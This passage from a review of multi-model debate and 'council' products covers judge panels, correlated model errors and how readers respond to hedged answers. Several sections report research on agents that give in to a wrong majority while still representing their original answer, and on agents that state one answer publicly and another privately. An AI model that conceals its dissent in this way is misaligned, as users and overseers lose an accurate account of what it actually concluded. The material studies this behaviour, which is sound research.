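| Solutions | 323 | 277 |
| First vote was four to three | 12 (3.7%) | 86 (31.1%) |
| First vote was unanimous | 38.7% | 9.0% |
| First majority was right | 92.0% | 70.8% |

This loss would distort a simple before-and-after comparison. Unanimity was 25.0% among all 600 solutions before the debate and 93.8% among the 323 that remained after one round, an apparent rise of 69 points. Among those 323 alone, unanimity rose by 55 points. Shu avoids the error by always comparing the same solutions.

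That correction makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how debate affects the hardest cases, because 86 of the 98 closest votes are missing. About 303 solutions were unanimous after one round, which is 50.5% of the original 600 and twice the share before the debate. This is a lower limit, because some of the missing 277 might also have become unanimous.

One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses. When Shu removed it from the panel, unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4% to 95.3% in one round. The result therefore doesn't depend on one unreliable judge, but because this check covered only 298 solutions, it provides little evidence about the missing cases. Shu suggests using unreadable replies as an easy way to flag cases that need a test or a human reviewer.

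### How much the lost disagreement was worth

Shu stresses that split votes had flagged two-thirds of the panel's errors before the debate. But about 60% of all the solutions had split votes, and those votes were wrong only slightly more often than unanimous ones (16 of 176, or 9%, compared with 8 of 115, or 7%). Unanimity was therefore a poor way to tell right verdicts from wrong ones, with an AUROC of only about 0.53.

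The size of the split was more useful. Among all 600 first votes, the majority was right in 65.3% of the four-to-three votes and 85.5% of the others. A reader who checked the close votes would find an error in about one in three, compared with one in seven elsewhere. After the debate, almost no close votes remained to check.

Shu also tested whether an outside check could correct the panel, replacing one judge's vote with the result of running 20% of a problem's tests. With seven judges, replacing one vote can change the outcome only if the vote is four to three. The check corrected two of the 291 solutions before the debate and none after one round.

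The experiment shows how agreement can make an extra vote useless, but replacing one vote in seven is a weak way to use a test. Shu counted a solution as correct only if it passed the full set of tests. Any solution that failed a sampled test was therefore wrong, and a system could reject it regardless of the panel's vote. Losing the disagreement matters more when checking every answer is impractical and the system has to choose which ones to check.

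### Agents that give in to a wrong majority

When an agent joins the majority, its stated answer may not reflect everything it has computed. Ni and Zou (2026, *Silent Dissent*) looked for traces of the original answer in the activations of four open models. They used questions that require two steps. To name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, for example, the model has to work out Spain, which they call the *bridge*, and then Madrid.

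The experiment had four steps:

1. The agent answered alone. Ni and Zou continued only if it was right.
2. Three scripted peers all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome.
3. The agent answered again.
4. Just before the second answer began, Ni and Zou checked whether the activations represented the original bridge.

Nobody had written "Spain" in the conversation, so any sign of it had to come from the model's own processing. Ni and Zou looked for one using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words an intermediate layer is preparing the model to produce. They measured how often the bridge appeared among the 100 highest-ranked tokens, then subtracted the same figure for an unrelated place. A score of 0.22 means the bridge appeared 22 percentage points more often than the unrelated place.

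In a second version, they hid the agent's first answer from it. The scores below are for agents that gave in.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Bridge score | Gave in, first answer hidden | Bridge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

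When the first answer was visible, three models clearly still represented the bridge after giving in, but Llama barely did. When that answer was hidden, all four still represented the bridge. The highest score, Qwen3.5-4B's 0.85, comes from only 54 replies. Giving in lowered the scores to 6–89% of their level when the peers agreed with the agent on the same questions.

Seeing its own first answer also greatly affected how often a model gave in to the others. Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time when it could see that answer and 89% of the time when it couldn't, though Llama gave in more often when it could. Developers who build a debate should therefore test whether to show each agent its own earlier answer.

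### Why a represented premise is not a belief

Ni and Zou call agents that give in but still represent the bridge "silent dissenters", and they say the term doesn't imply a belief. The model may compute Spain again whenever it reads a question about the Sagrada Familia. In a third version of the test, the agents had not answered before the peers spoke. Those that stated the majority's answer still represented the bridge, although they had no earlier view to abandon.

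Agents that gave in also represented a place underlying the peers' answer more often than agents that had only heard the wrong answer mentioned. If a model can represent both Spain and Italy at once, finding one of them doesn't show which it accepts. A low score doesn't show this either. When a coordinator told agents to state a given answer whatever they believed, the score fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and nearly to zero for the other models, although their first answers had been correct.

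Steering gives limited evidence that the bridge can still affect the answer. Adding the original bridge's direction to the activations made the original answer the most likely one in 41% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B. Adding the direction of an unrelated place did so in 8% and 9% of cases, respectively. The bridge's direction had no such effect in Gemma or Llama. Ni and Zou also chose the best steering strength after seeing the results.

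They report several failures. They originally planned to read the letter of a multiple-choice answer from the activations. In a check where agents were told to report a different letter, the method never ranked the agent's own letter first in 1,000 cases, so it couldn't detect a difference known to exist. They also planned a test with people as bridges, but dropped it when it failed its preliminary checks. They expected agents that had already answered to represent the bridge more strongly, but this was true only of Gemma.

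The method didn't produce a better vote either. When three copies of a model debated freely, the answers Ni and Zou read from the activations were no more accurate than the stated ones after one round (71% compared with 76% for Qwen3.5-4B). Only Llama gave in often enough in these debates to analyse, with 29 cases and an average score of 0.20. The study gives reason to doubt that a final vote shows full agreement, but its readings are still too uncertain to show users as minority opinions.

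### When agents withhold dissent

Asking an agent for a private answer is simpler than reading its activations. In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) had each agent give a public answer in every round and used a separate prompt to ask for one that no other agent would see.

In the main task, five agents chose which of two candidates to hire. A shared briefing listed three good findings about the weaker candidate and one about the stronger. Including their private notes, most agents saw four good findings for the weaker candidate and three for the stronger. An informed agent had better notes and saw four for the weaker and five for the stronger. The first vote was therefore often wrong, but the agents could find the right answer by sharing their notes.

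Mansuri and colleagues describe such a discussion with three rates:

- The *withholding rate*, c, is how often an agent states the majority's answer after privately giving a different one.
- The *internalisation rate*, a, is how often such an agent's private answer also changes to the majority's.
- The *net correction rate*, γ, is how much more often agents that face dissent move from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

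When nearly everyone is wrong, the few agents with the right answer gain support only if voiced dissent corrects more agents than conformity converts:

(1 − c) × γ > c × a, or c < γ / (γ + a)

With γ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.55. If agents withhold dissent 40% of the time, the two sides are 0.36 and 0.20, so the correct minority grows. If they withhold it 70% of the time, the two sides are 0.18 and 0.35, so the minority shrinks.

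In tests of nine models, discussion improved accuracy less when a team's withholding rate was further above its threshold. The pattern held on the hiring task and two other benchmarks but was unclear on a fourth. Telling agents to answer honestly reduced withholding, and telling them to value team cohesion increased it. Switching reasoning off or to its lowest setting made discussion more useful on the hiring task in all six models that allowed the comparison. With reasoning on, the models' private answers moved to the majority at least as often as with it off or at its lowest setting, and the models tended to share only findings that supported their own choice.

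"Withholding" is a misleading name for some of these cases, because the rate also includes agents whose private answers had changed, even if they changed in response to new evidence. Mansuri and colleagues also replaced every public answer with the agent's private one, which should help if agents are hiding their answers. It helped only GPT-4o mini. The other three models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Deliberate concealment may therefore be less common in newer models than the rates suggest. The private answer is also only a reply to another prompt, and the researchers don't claim that it is what the model believes.

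### When a minority should overrule the majority

Models sometimes still disagree after a debate, and the system then has to decide whether to trust the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) ran two rounds of debate between GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,754 questions. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

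They tried to identify those 175 cases with a small statistical classifier. It used 22 features of the debate, such as how many endorsements each side received, whether the dissenter kept its position, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. They compared the classifier with asking GPT-4o to read the debate and decide.

| Method | Majority errors corrected | Right majorities overturned | Change in accuracy |
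|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust the dissenter | 175 | 511 | −19.2 points |
| GPT-4o decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| Classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |

The classifier did better because it intervened less often. Its gain is probably somewhat overstated, because He and colleagues chose its threshold separately for each dataset using the same predictions they scored. With the best single threshold for all the datasets, the gain was 1.1 points.

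The counts also support Shu's warning about unanimity after a debate. Each question in WinoGrande, one of the datasets, has two possible answers (which of two nouns a word refers to), so if the dissenter is wrong, the majority is right. The majority was right on 129 of 150 split votes (86%) and unanimous panels were right on about 152 of 182 questions (84%), so agreement at the end of those debates was not a useful sign of accuracy.

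The classifier missed 136 of the 175 correct dissenters. If the system had shown the minority's answer beside the majority's, the user would have seen the right answer in all 175 cases, but also a wrong alternative in the other 511. As with hedged answers, that seems worthwhile only if the user has time to check.

### Reporting the votes taken before the debate

Shu recommends running any outside check on the first votes, before the judges see their peers' votes or even reconsider their own. The same order makes sense for informing users. A system can ask each model separately, save the answers without any extra model calls, and then start a debate.

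The first votes shouldn't always determine the answer. In the hiring task, most agents began with too little information, and sharing what they knew in a discussion could correct their votes. A system should therefore report the first votes as evidence of disagreement and the final answer as the panel's conclusion, along with the reason for any change if it is clear.

| First votes | After the debate | Possible reply |
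|---|---|---|
| All seven say 1931 | All seven say 1931 | "The bridge opened in 1931." |
| Four say 1931, three say 1932 | All seven say 1931 | "Probably 1931, though three of the seven models first answered 1932." |
| Five say 1931, two say 1932 | All seven say 1932 | "1932. Most models first answered 1931, but changed after one cited the opening notice." |
| Four say it was worth the cost, three say it was not | The same split | "The models disagree about whether the benefits justified the cost." |

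Reporting every dissenting vote would create too many warnings. In Shu's 291 solutions, a warning on each split vote would have flagged 176 solutions to catch 16 errors. It seems better to mention only close votes, and to set the cutoff using past cases with known answers. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) similarly uses the pattern of disagreement between agents to predict when human review may be useful in content moderation.

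The text of a debate is a poor guide to how the models vote. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had panels of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the panel, the models reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of friendly replies but only 10% to 19% of hostile ones. Yet they kept their first choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A summary of the discussion could therefore make the same panel look united or divided, depending on the tone the developer requested.

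Qian's models, which included the GPT-5.6 family, kept their positions far more often than Shu's weakest judges did. Qian's questions had no right answer to converge on, which may explain part of the difference. On contested questions, the first and final votes may often match, and a system that saves both can show when they do.

Developers can also try to reduce conformity during the debate. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a controller to choose which peers' answers each model sees. Another method, DebUnc, attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message. These changes may make the final vote more reliable, but a system that uses them should still save the first votes, since it can't reconstruct them once the models have read each other's answers. Even the first votes can all be wrong if the models share an error.

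## Products that show several models' answers

Some products now send a question to several models and show the user each answer, along with a summary written by another model. One is LLM Council, a free program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Perplexity, an AI search company, and Microsoft each sell a feature called Model Council. In all three, the models answer before they see each other's work, so their initial disagreements aren't lost in a debate. The summary can still leave disagreements out, and agreement between the models is weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it looks.

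### Karpathy's LLM Council

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, released LLM Council in November 2025. He had wanted several models to help him read a book. Language Log's *LLM Council* (2025) quotes his short description of the program, and VentureBeat explains its three stages:

1. The program sends the question to a panel, by default GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.
2. The models receive one another's answers without names attached and rank them for accuracy and insight.
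3. A "chairman" model, by default Gemini 3, reads the question, the answers and the rankings, and writes the final reply.

Analytics Vidhya's walk-through, *LLM Council*, shows that the user can open each answer, each model's ranking and a combined ranking, so someone who reads everything will see any disagreement. But the chairman writes a single answer, and most people will probably read that first. If three models give 1931 as the year the bridge opened and one gives 1932, the chairman may write only "1931".

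The rankings don't solve this problem, because they show which answers the models preferred, not where the answers conflict. For example, a clear answer that gives the year as 1931 might rank first, a clear answer with 1932 second, and a rambling answer with 1931 last. A user who saw only the order wouldn't know that the top two gave different years.

The answer that models rank highest also isn't necessarily the most accurate. When Karpathy read book chapters with the program, the models consistently ranked GPT-5.1 highest and Claude lowest. He found GPT-5.1 too wordy and preferred Gemini's shorter answers, though this is one person's impression of one kind of task. VentureBeat suggests that the models may all prefer long or confident text. However, Karpathy also noticed that the models were often willing to rank another model's answer above their own.

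LLM Council can be used by anyone who can install it and has access to the models through OpenRouter, a service that connects to many providers. It has no login system, and Karpathy has said he won't support the program. He wrote it quickly for his own use and did not present it as a tested way to get more accurate answers.

### Perplexity's Model Council

Perplexity launched its Model Council on 5 February 2026. The user picks three models, which answer the question independently, and a synthesiser then compares the answers. According to Mint's *Perplexity unveils Model Council to compare answers across AI models*, a table shows where the models agree, where they differ and which insights only one offered. The user can also open each full answer. At launch, the feature was available only on the web and only to subscribers to the paid Max plan, though Perplexity indicated that it might extend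 it to its Pro plan.

This design shows the user where models disagree, which LLM Council's final answer doesn't necessarily do. The main risk is how the synthesiser classifies disagreements. CIOL reports that the synthesiser resolves conflicts where possible before marking what remains. If two models give 1931 and one gives 1932, the synthesiser might treat 1932 as a mistake and list the year under agreement. 1931 might be right, but the user would have to open all three answers to discover the conflict.

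Perplexity advertised "a more accurate, higher-confidence answer" in its launch post on X (reproduced in LeBigData's *Perplexity lance Model Council*, 2026). The company also claims that comparing models reduces hallucinations and blind spots. Neither LeBigData nor Mint reports a test that supports these claims. LeBigData warns that when several models agree, their answer can seem more reliable than it is.

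The two parts of the slogan need different evidence. Perplexity could show that the council's answers are more accurate by comparing them with those of its best single model on questions with known answers. To justify higher confidence, it would have to show that unanimous answers are right as often as users are likely to assume.

### Model Council in Microsoft's Researcher

Researcher is an agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches the web and a user's work files and writes long reports. Microsoft added Model Council to it on 30 March 2026. The announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes a panel of one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model, each of which writes a complete report. A separate judge model, unnamed in the announcement, then summarizes the main findings, where the reports agree or differ, and what each report adds.

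The judge is supposed to note differences in size, framing and interpretation as well as outright contradictions. For example, one report might put a market at £2 billion and the other at £3 billion, or one might call a fall in sales temporary while the other calls it a decline. Noting these differences is more useful than taking a vote, since two reports on a complex question rarely reach simple opposite conclusions. A panel of two also has no majority, so the judge can't dismiss one side for being outnumbered.

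Keeping both reports lets the user check the summary. However, two long reports may contain hundreds of claims, and a short summary has to omit most of their differences. A user who trusts the summary to list every important conflict could miss one that the judge didn't detect or rated as minor. The judge could compare individual claims, as Liu and colleagues did with documents, but that would require many more model calls.

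Access to Microsoft's feature is more restricted than access to the other two products. As of late August 2026, users still needed a Copilot licence, membership of Frontier (Microsoft's programme for trying features early) and an administrator's permission to use Anthropic's models. In its product roadmap, Microsoft (2026) lists the feature as in development and recommends it for high-stakes decisions.

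### A benchmark for a different feature

Microsoft launched Critique and Model Council on the same day but has published test results only for Critique. In Critique, GPT writes a draft, and Claude reviews it for weak sources, gaps and unsupported claims, then produces an improved version. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* lists Critique as the default when Anthropic's models are enabled, while users have to select Model Council themselves.

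Suppose GPT drafts a report with the year 1931 in it, and Claude's review changes the year to 1932. Critique, Researcher's default, gives the user a finished report with 1932 in it and doesn't show that the models disagreed. With Model Council, the user gets two reports, one with each year.

The tests used DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks in ten subject areas. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded each report on factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations, with five runs per task. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. Microsoft describes this as a 13.88% improvement, which implies scores of about 57 and 50. Critique also scored higher than Researcher using a single model, by 3.33 points for breadth and depth, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The improvement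 was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas.

These are Microsoft's own results, and The Decoder's *Microsoft rolls out Copilot Cowork more broadly* notes that the comparison left out OpenAI's newer Deep Research, which is based on GPT-5. The comparison with a single model also doesn't show that a second company's model was necessary, because a second pass by the same model might have produced part of the gain. None of the four grades measures whether a report discloses conflicting evidence or disagreement between models, so even a large improvement on DRACO would be little evidence of how well Model Council's summaries do this.

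General release may be some way off. Microsoft (2026) has listed July and December 2026 as release dates for Critique in its roadmap, but the late-August support page still restricted both features to Frontier members.

| | LLM Council | Perplexity's Model Council | Microsoft's Model Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | Four models by default | Three models chosen by the user | One OpenAI and one Anthropic model |
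| What the user sees | Answers, rankings and a final reply | Table of agreement, differences and unique insights, with full answers available | Two full reports and a comparison |
| What the synthesiser may drop | The existence of a conflict | Conflicts it considers resolved | Differences that don't fit in the summary |
| Evidence offered | Karpathy's impressions | Advertising claims | None for this feature (benchmark scores for Critique only) |

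### What a unanimous answer is worth

All three products encourage users to treat agreement as reassuring. How reassuring it should be depends on whether the models make their mistakes independently.

Suppose three models answer a yes/no question and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, then

all three right = 0.8³ = 0.512

all three wrong = 0.2³ = 0.008

The models all agree in 52% of cases (0.512 + 0.008), and in about 1.5% of those cases (0.008 / 0.52) they are wrong.

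Now suppose that in half of all cases the models succeed or fail together, as if they were one model, and that in the other half they are independent. Each is still right 80% of the time, but

all three right = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656

all three wrong = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

The models are now unanimous in 76% of cases, and 13.7% of those unanimous answers are wrong (0.104 / 0.76), about nine times the rate when the models err independently. Users would also see unanimous answers more often, so the panel would look more dependable even though its agreement was weaker evidence that an answer was correct.

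Whether the models' errors are independent or shared, the majority in a two-to-one vote is right 80% of the time. A unanimous vote raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 98.5% when errors are independent, but only to 86.3% when they are shared.

A small amount of dependence is enough to do damage. If the models succeed or fail together in only a tenth of cases, 4.8% of their unanimous answers are wrong, three times the figure for independent models. Adding more models doesn't fix the problem either:

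| Models in the panel | Unanimous answers that are wrong, if errors are independent | If the models succeed or fail together half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.9% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 13.7% |
| 4 | 0.4% | 14.3% |

Each new model greatly reduces the risk that a unanimous answer is wrong if the models' errors are independent, but barely changes it if the errors are shared. With shared errors, the fourth model even raises the risk slightly. A larger panel rarely agrees by chance, so most of its unanimous answers come from cases where the models behave like a single model, and in those cases they are wrong 20% of the time.

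Models can make mistakes on the same questions without copying from each other, because most models will fail on the hardest questions. As a rough indication of the effect, 8 of the 115 unanimous verdicts that Shu's seven judges reached before the debate were wrong. If each judge had been right 80% of the time with independent errors, only about one unanimous verdict in 16,000 would have been wrong.

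### How often different models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard.

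| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42.3% | 60% |
| Expected if wrong answers were random | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Pairs above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues' percentages measure how often two models gave the same answer on questions both got wrong. The "half of all cases" in the worked example is instead about how often models are wrong at the same time. On a yes/no question, two wrong models always give the same answer, so Kim and colleagues' measure would be 100% whether or not the errors were independent.

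When a question has several possible wrong answers, agreement between models is less reliable if they tend to choose the same wrong one. Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. If they err independently and choose wrong options at random, 2.0% of their matching answers are wrong. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time when both err, as on Helm, this rises to 3.6%. It reaches 9.1% if, in addition, they always succeed or fail together on half of the questions and err independently on the rest.

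Products usually choose models from different companies, which ought to make their errors less alike. On Helm this seemed to help very little, as sharing a company raised a pair's agreement on errors by only about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. The regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, but about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Mixing models looks more useful in the Hugging Face data, where a shared company added about seven points and a shared underlying architecture about eight, compared with five for the same increase in both models' accuracy.

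The accuracy effect is a problem for councils built from the strongest models. Kim and colleagues note that a separate 2025 study by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Part of the pattern could come from the tests. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the right answer, and their agreement will count as a shared error. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, which still matters to users because a panel is likely to repeat a tempting mistake. The models on the leaderboards are also older than those in today's councils, so the rate for current models may differ.

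The study's third dataset provides a measure closer to the error correlation in the worked example. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with their own on 450 pairs of résumés and job descriptions. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65, compared with 0.5 for any two models' errors in the worked example. But 0.65 is probably too high, because the human ratings are subjective and an odd one makes every model appear to err in the same direction.

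Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms ranking at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When the models did the ranking, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case unanimous rejection was correct. Still, an applicant or employer who saw 20 rejections could easily mistake them for 20 independent opinions.

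Models can share errors that come from the sources they read as well as from their training. Both models in Microsoft's council can search the web and the user's files. If the files contain an old price list, both reports may include the same price from it, and the judge would list that price as a point of agreement.

### When the synthesiser shares the error

A chairman or judge model can add to the problem. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. The judges gave too much credit to models less accurate than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake. They gave too little credit to more accurate models, whose correct answers they sometimes marked wrong. The inflation was especially large for some models from the judge's own company.

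This is a concern for LLM Council's default setup, in which Gemini is both a panel member and the chairman. If Gemini wrongly gives 1932 as the year the bridge opened, it may favour its own answer over three that give 1931. The rankings could counteract this, as could the other models' reasoning, which the judges in the experiment did not use. Microsoft's and Perplexity's synthesisers also use full answers, so they may do better than the experiment suggests.

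Replacing the chairman with a model from outside the panel would at least stop the chairman from judging its own answer. Ordinary software could also compare simple answers such as dates and figures. If it finds both 1931 and 1932, it can require the final reply to mention both, whichever one the chairman would choose.

### Claims that only one model makes

Perplexity's table and Microsoft's summary both have a place for points that only one model raised, which Perplexity calls "unique insights" and Microsoft calls "unique contributions." Such a point may be something valuable that the other models missed, or it may be made up. Methods such as semantic entropy treat a lack of support from other samples as a warning sign.

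The favourable name could mislead a user who is checking facts. If one model of three says that a local newspaper criticised the bridge's cost, "only one model mentions this" would be a more neutral label, and a link to the article would be better still. The risk is smaller for creative work, because an unusual idea doesn't have to be true. However, Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett (2025) in which models' answers to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's answers did. A council may therefore offer less variety than users might expect from the number of models, even for brainstorming, one of the uses Perplexity recommends.

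### Testing a council before relying on it

A developer could test these displays without much new research. To learn how well agreement predicts a correct answer, it could run the council on questions with known answers and record how often unanimous and split answers were right. The questions should resemble those that users actually ask, because the models may share more errors in some subjects than in others. The product could then show the measured error rate whenever it reports that the models agree.

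People would check the summaries against the full answers and count the disagreements the synthesiser left out and any it invented.

If unanimous answers in the bridge question's category had been wrong 14% of the time, the product could display: "All three models gave the answer 1931, but when they have agreed on similar questions, they have been wrong about one time in seven." A user writing a plaque for the bridge would then know to look up the date.

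## How readers respond to hedged and confident answers

In experiments, hedges change how much people trust an AI's answer. They improve people's own answers less reliably, mainly when the AI is often wrong and people have another way to find the answer. For example, someone who reads that three models have agreed on a wrong answer about one time in seven may look up the bridge's opening date, or may put 1931 on the plaque anyway.

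### A search engine that hedged at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. Participants could use any resources, including the web. Most also saw answers from "AI System A", a fictional search engine whose replies came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. The researchers chose four questions that the system answered correctly and four that it answered incorrectly.

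They assigned participants at random to four groups:

- *No AI* (114 people): no answers from the system.
- *No hedges* (104): every answer began with a plain "Yes" or "No".
- *First-person hedges* (92): half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me".
- *Impersonal hedges* (94): half began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

The rest of each answer was identical in all versions. Kim and colleagues chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was right.

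| | No AI | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Gave the right answer | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Minutes per question | 1.57 | 2.13 | 2.10 | 2.03 |

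First-person hedges lowered readers' agreement, confidence and willingness to use the system, and raised their accuracy. All four differences from the group without hedges were statistically significant, while impersonal hedges produced no statistically significant differences.

People without the AI were the most accurate and the fastest, partly because the AI was wrong half the time. Seeing the AI's unhedged answers raised accuracy from 77.9% to 88.5% when the AI was right, but lowered it from 64.7% to 33.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be right more than about 75% of the time to raise accuracy overall.

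### What hedges did to right and wrong answers

An exploratory analysis compared hedged and unhedged answers within the two groups that saw hedges. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

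In both groups, hedging a wrong answer helped more than hedging a right one hurt. The balance depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability a, hedging its answers at random changes readers' accuracy by

(1 − a) × gain on wrong answers − a × loss on right answers

For first-person hedges, the gain was 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and the loss was 3.0 when it was right, so random hedging stops helping once the AI is right about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 and the loss 11.7, which puts the threshold at about 57%. These thresholds are rough because they rest on eight questions and assume that readers would react the same way to a better system. They still suggest that hedges that helped users of an unreliable search engine in 2023 could leave users of a more accurate one worse off, unless the system hedges its wrong answers more often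 than its right ones.

### First-person or impersonal?

Microsoft draws on the study in its design guidance and recommends first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems…". It also warns that such measures can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

The case for first-person hedges is weaker than the contrast in significance suggests. When Kim and colleagues compared the two kinds of hedge directly, only willingness to use the system differed significantly. On individual answers, the impersonal hedge lowered agreement more, from 84.7% to 70.9%, while the first-person hedge lowered it from 79.5% to 73.4%, a difference that was not significant.

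Part of the first-person group's advantage seems to come from answers the AI gave without a hedge. When those answers were wrong, 43.6% of that group's own answers were right, compared with 32.8% in the impersonal group. Seeing "I'm not sure" often may make people warier of all of a system's answers. That is useful if half of the answers are wrong, but it doesn't help people identify the wrong ones.

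Readers also inferred different causes from the two wordings. Asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 51.5% of the impersonal group mentioned conflicting or unreliable information or a hard question, compared with 41.3% of the first-person group. The first-person group more often mentioned limits of the AI itself (20.7% versus 7.4%). This gives developers another reason to match the wording to the cause. If historians know when a bridge opened but the model can't reliably give the date, "It's not clear when the bridge opened" would wrongly suggest that historians don't know.

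None of the hedges in the experiment included an alternative answer, so the results don't show how readers would respond to "probably 1931, though 1932 is possible".

### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) started with the model's own confidence, computed from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Across two experiments, 301 participants read the models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

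The first experiment used the models' ordinary explanations. The table gives the AUROC for each model's own confidence and for readers' estimates.

| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities therefore contained information about which answers to doubt, but little of it reached readers. Steyvers and colleagues call this the *discrimination gap*. They also found a *calibration gap*, meaning that the models' own confidence matched their accuracy much better than readers' estimates did. On the multiple-choice questions, readers mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were no better at judging the answers.

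The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. The researchers wanted examples at every level of model confidence, so they picked many difficult questions, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly. Anyone used to better results from a chatbot would have overestimated its accuracy on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones.

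### Longer explanations

The second experiment varied the model's stated confidence ("not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Readers' own confidence rose with each step up in the model's stated confidence.

Readers also had more confidence in long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones (24 to 34 words), and more in short ones than in a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is A". The extra text didn't help them judge the answer, with an AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

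Describing a model's internal disagreement at length might mislead readers. Three paragraphs on why 1931 and 1932 are both possible might raise the reader's trust in 1931 simply because the explanation is long. Mentioning the other year in a single clause seems safer, though the experiment didn't test that.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sound more confident than the model's probabilities justify. Training on human preferences may favour long, convincing explanations because people tend to choose them. Or, once a model has written an answer, it may produce whatever text best supports that answer.

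### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

To estimate the effect of accurate hedges, Steyvers and colleagues reused the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence: "not sure" for low, "somewhat sure" for medium and "sure" for high. In this subset, readers were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models.

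This is a simulation, since no participant saw a full set of well-matched replies. Someone who did might learn over time to take the hedges seriously, which could make the effect larger.

However, when participants answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after reading the AI's answers, the matched wording did not make them more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. Across all these experiments, people chose the AI's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI was right on 39% of the same questions.

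In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, accuracy rose even though the hedges carried no information. Participants could search the web, and in the first-person group the share who reported doing so rose from 23.0% on unhedged answers to 34.1% on hedged ones. Much of a hedge's value therefore seems to come from prompting readers to check the answer. If a reader has no time or means to look it up, an honest "probably 1931" may not change what they write down.

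### Cues other than wording

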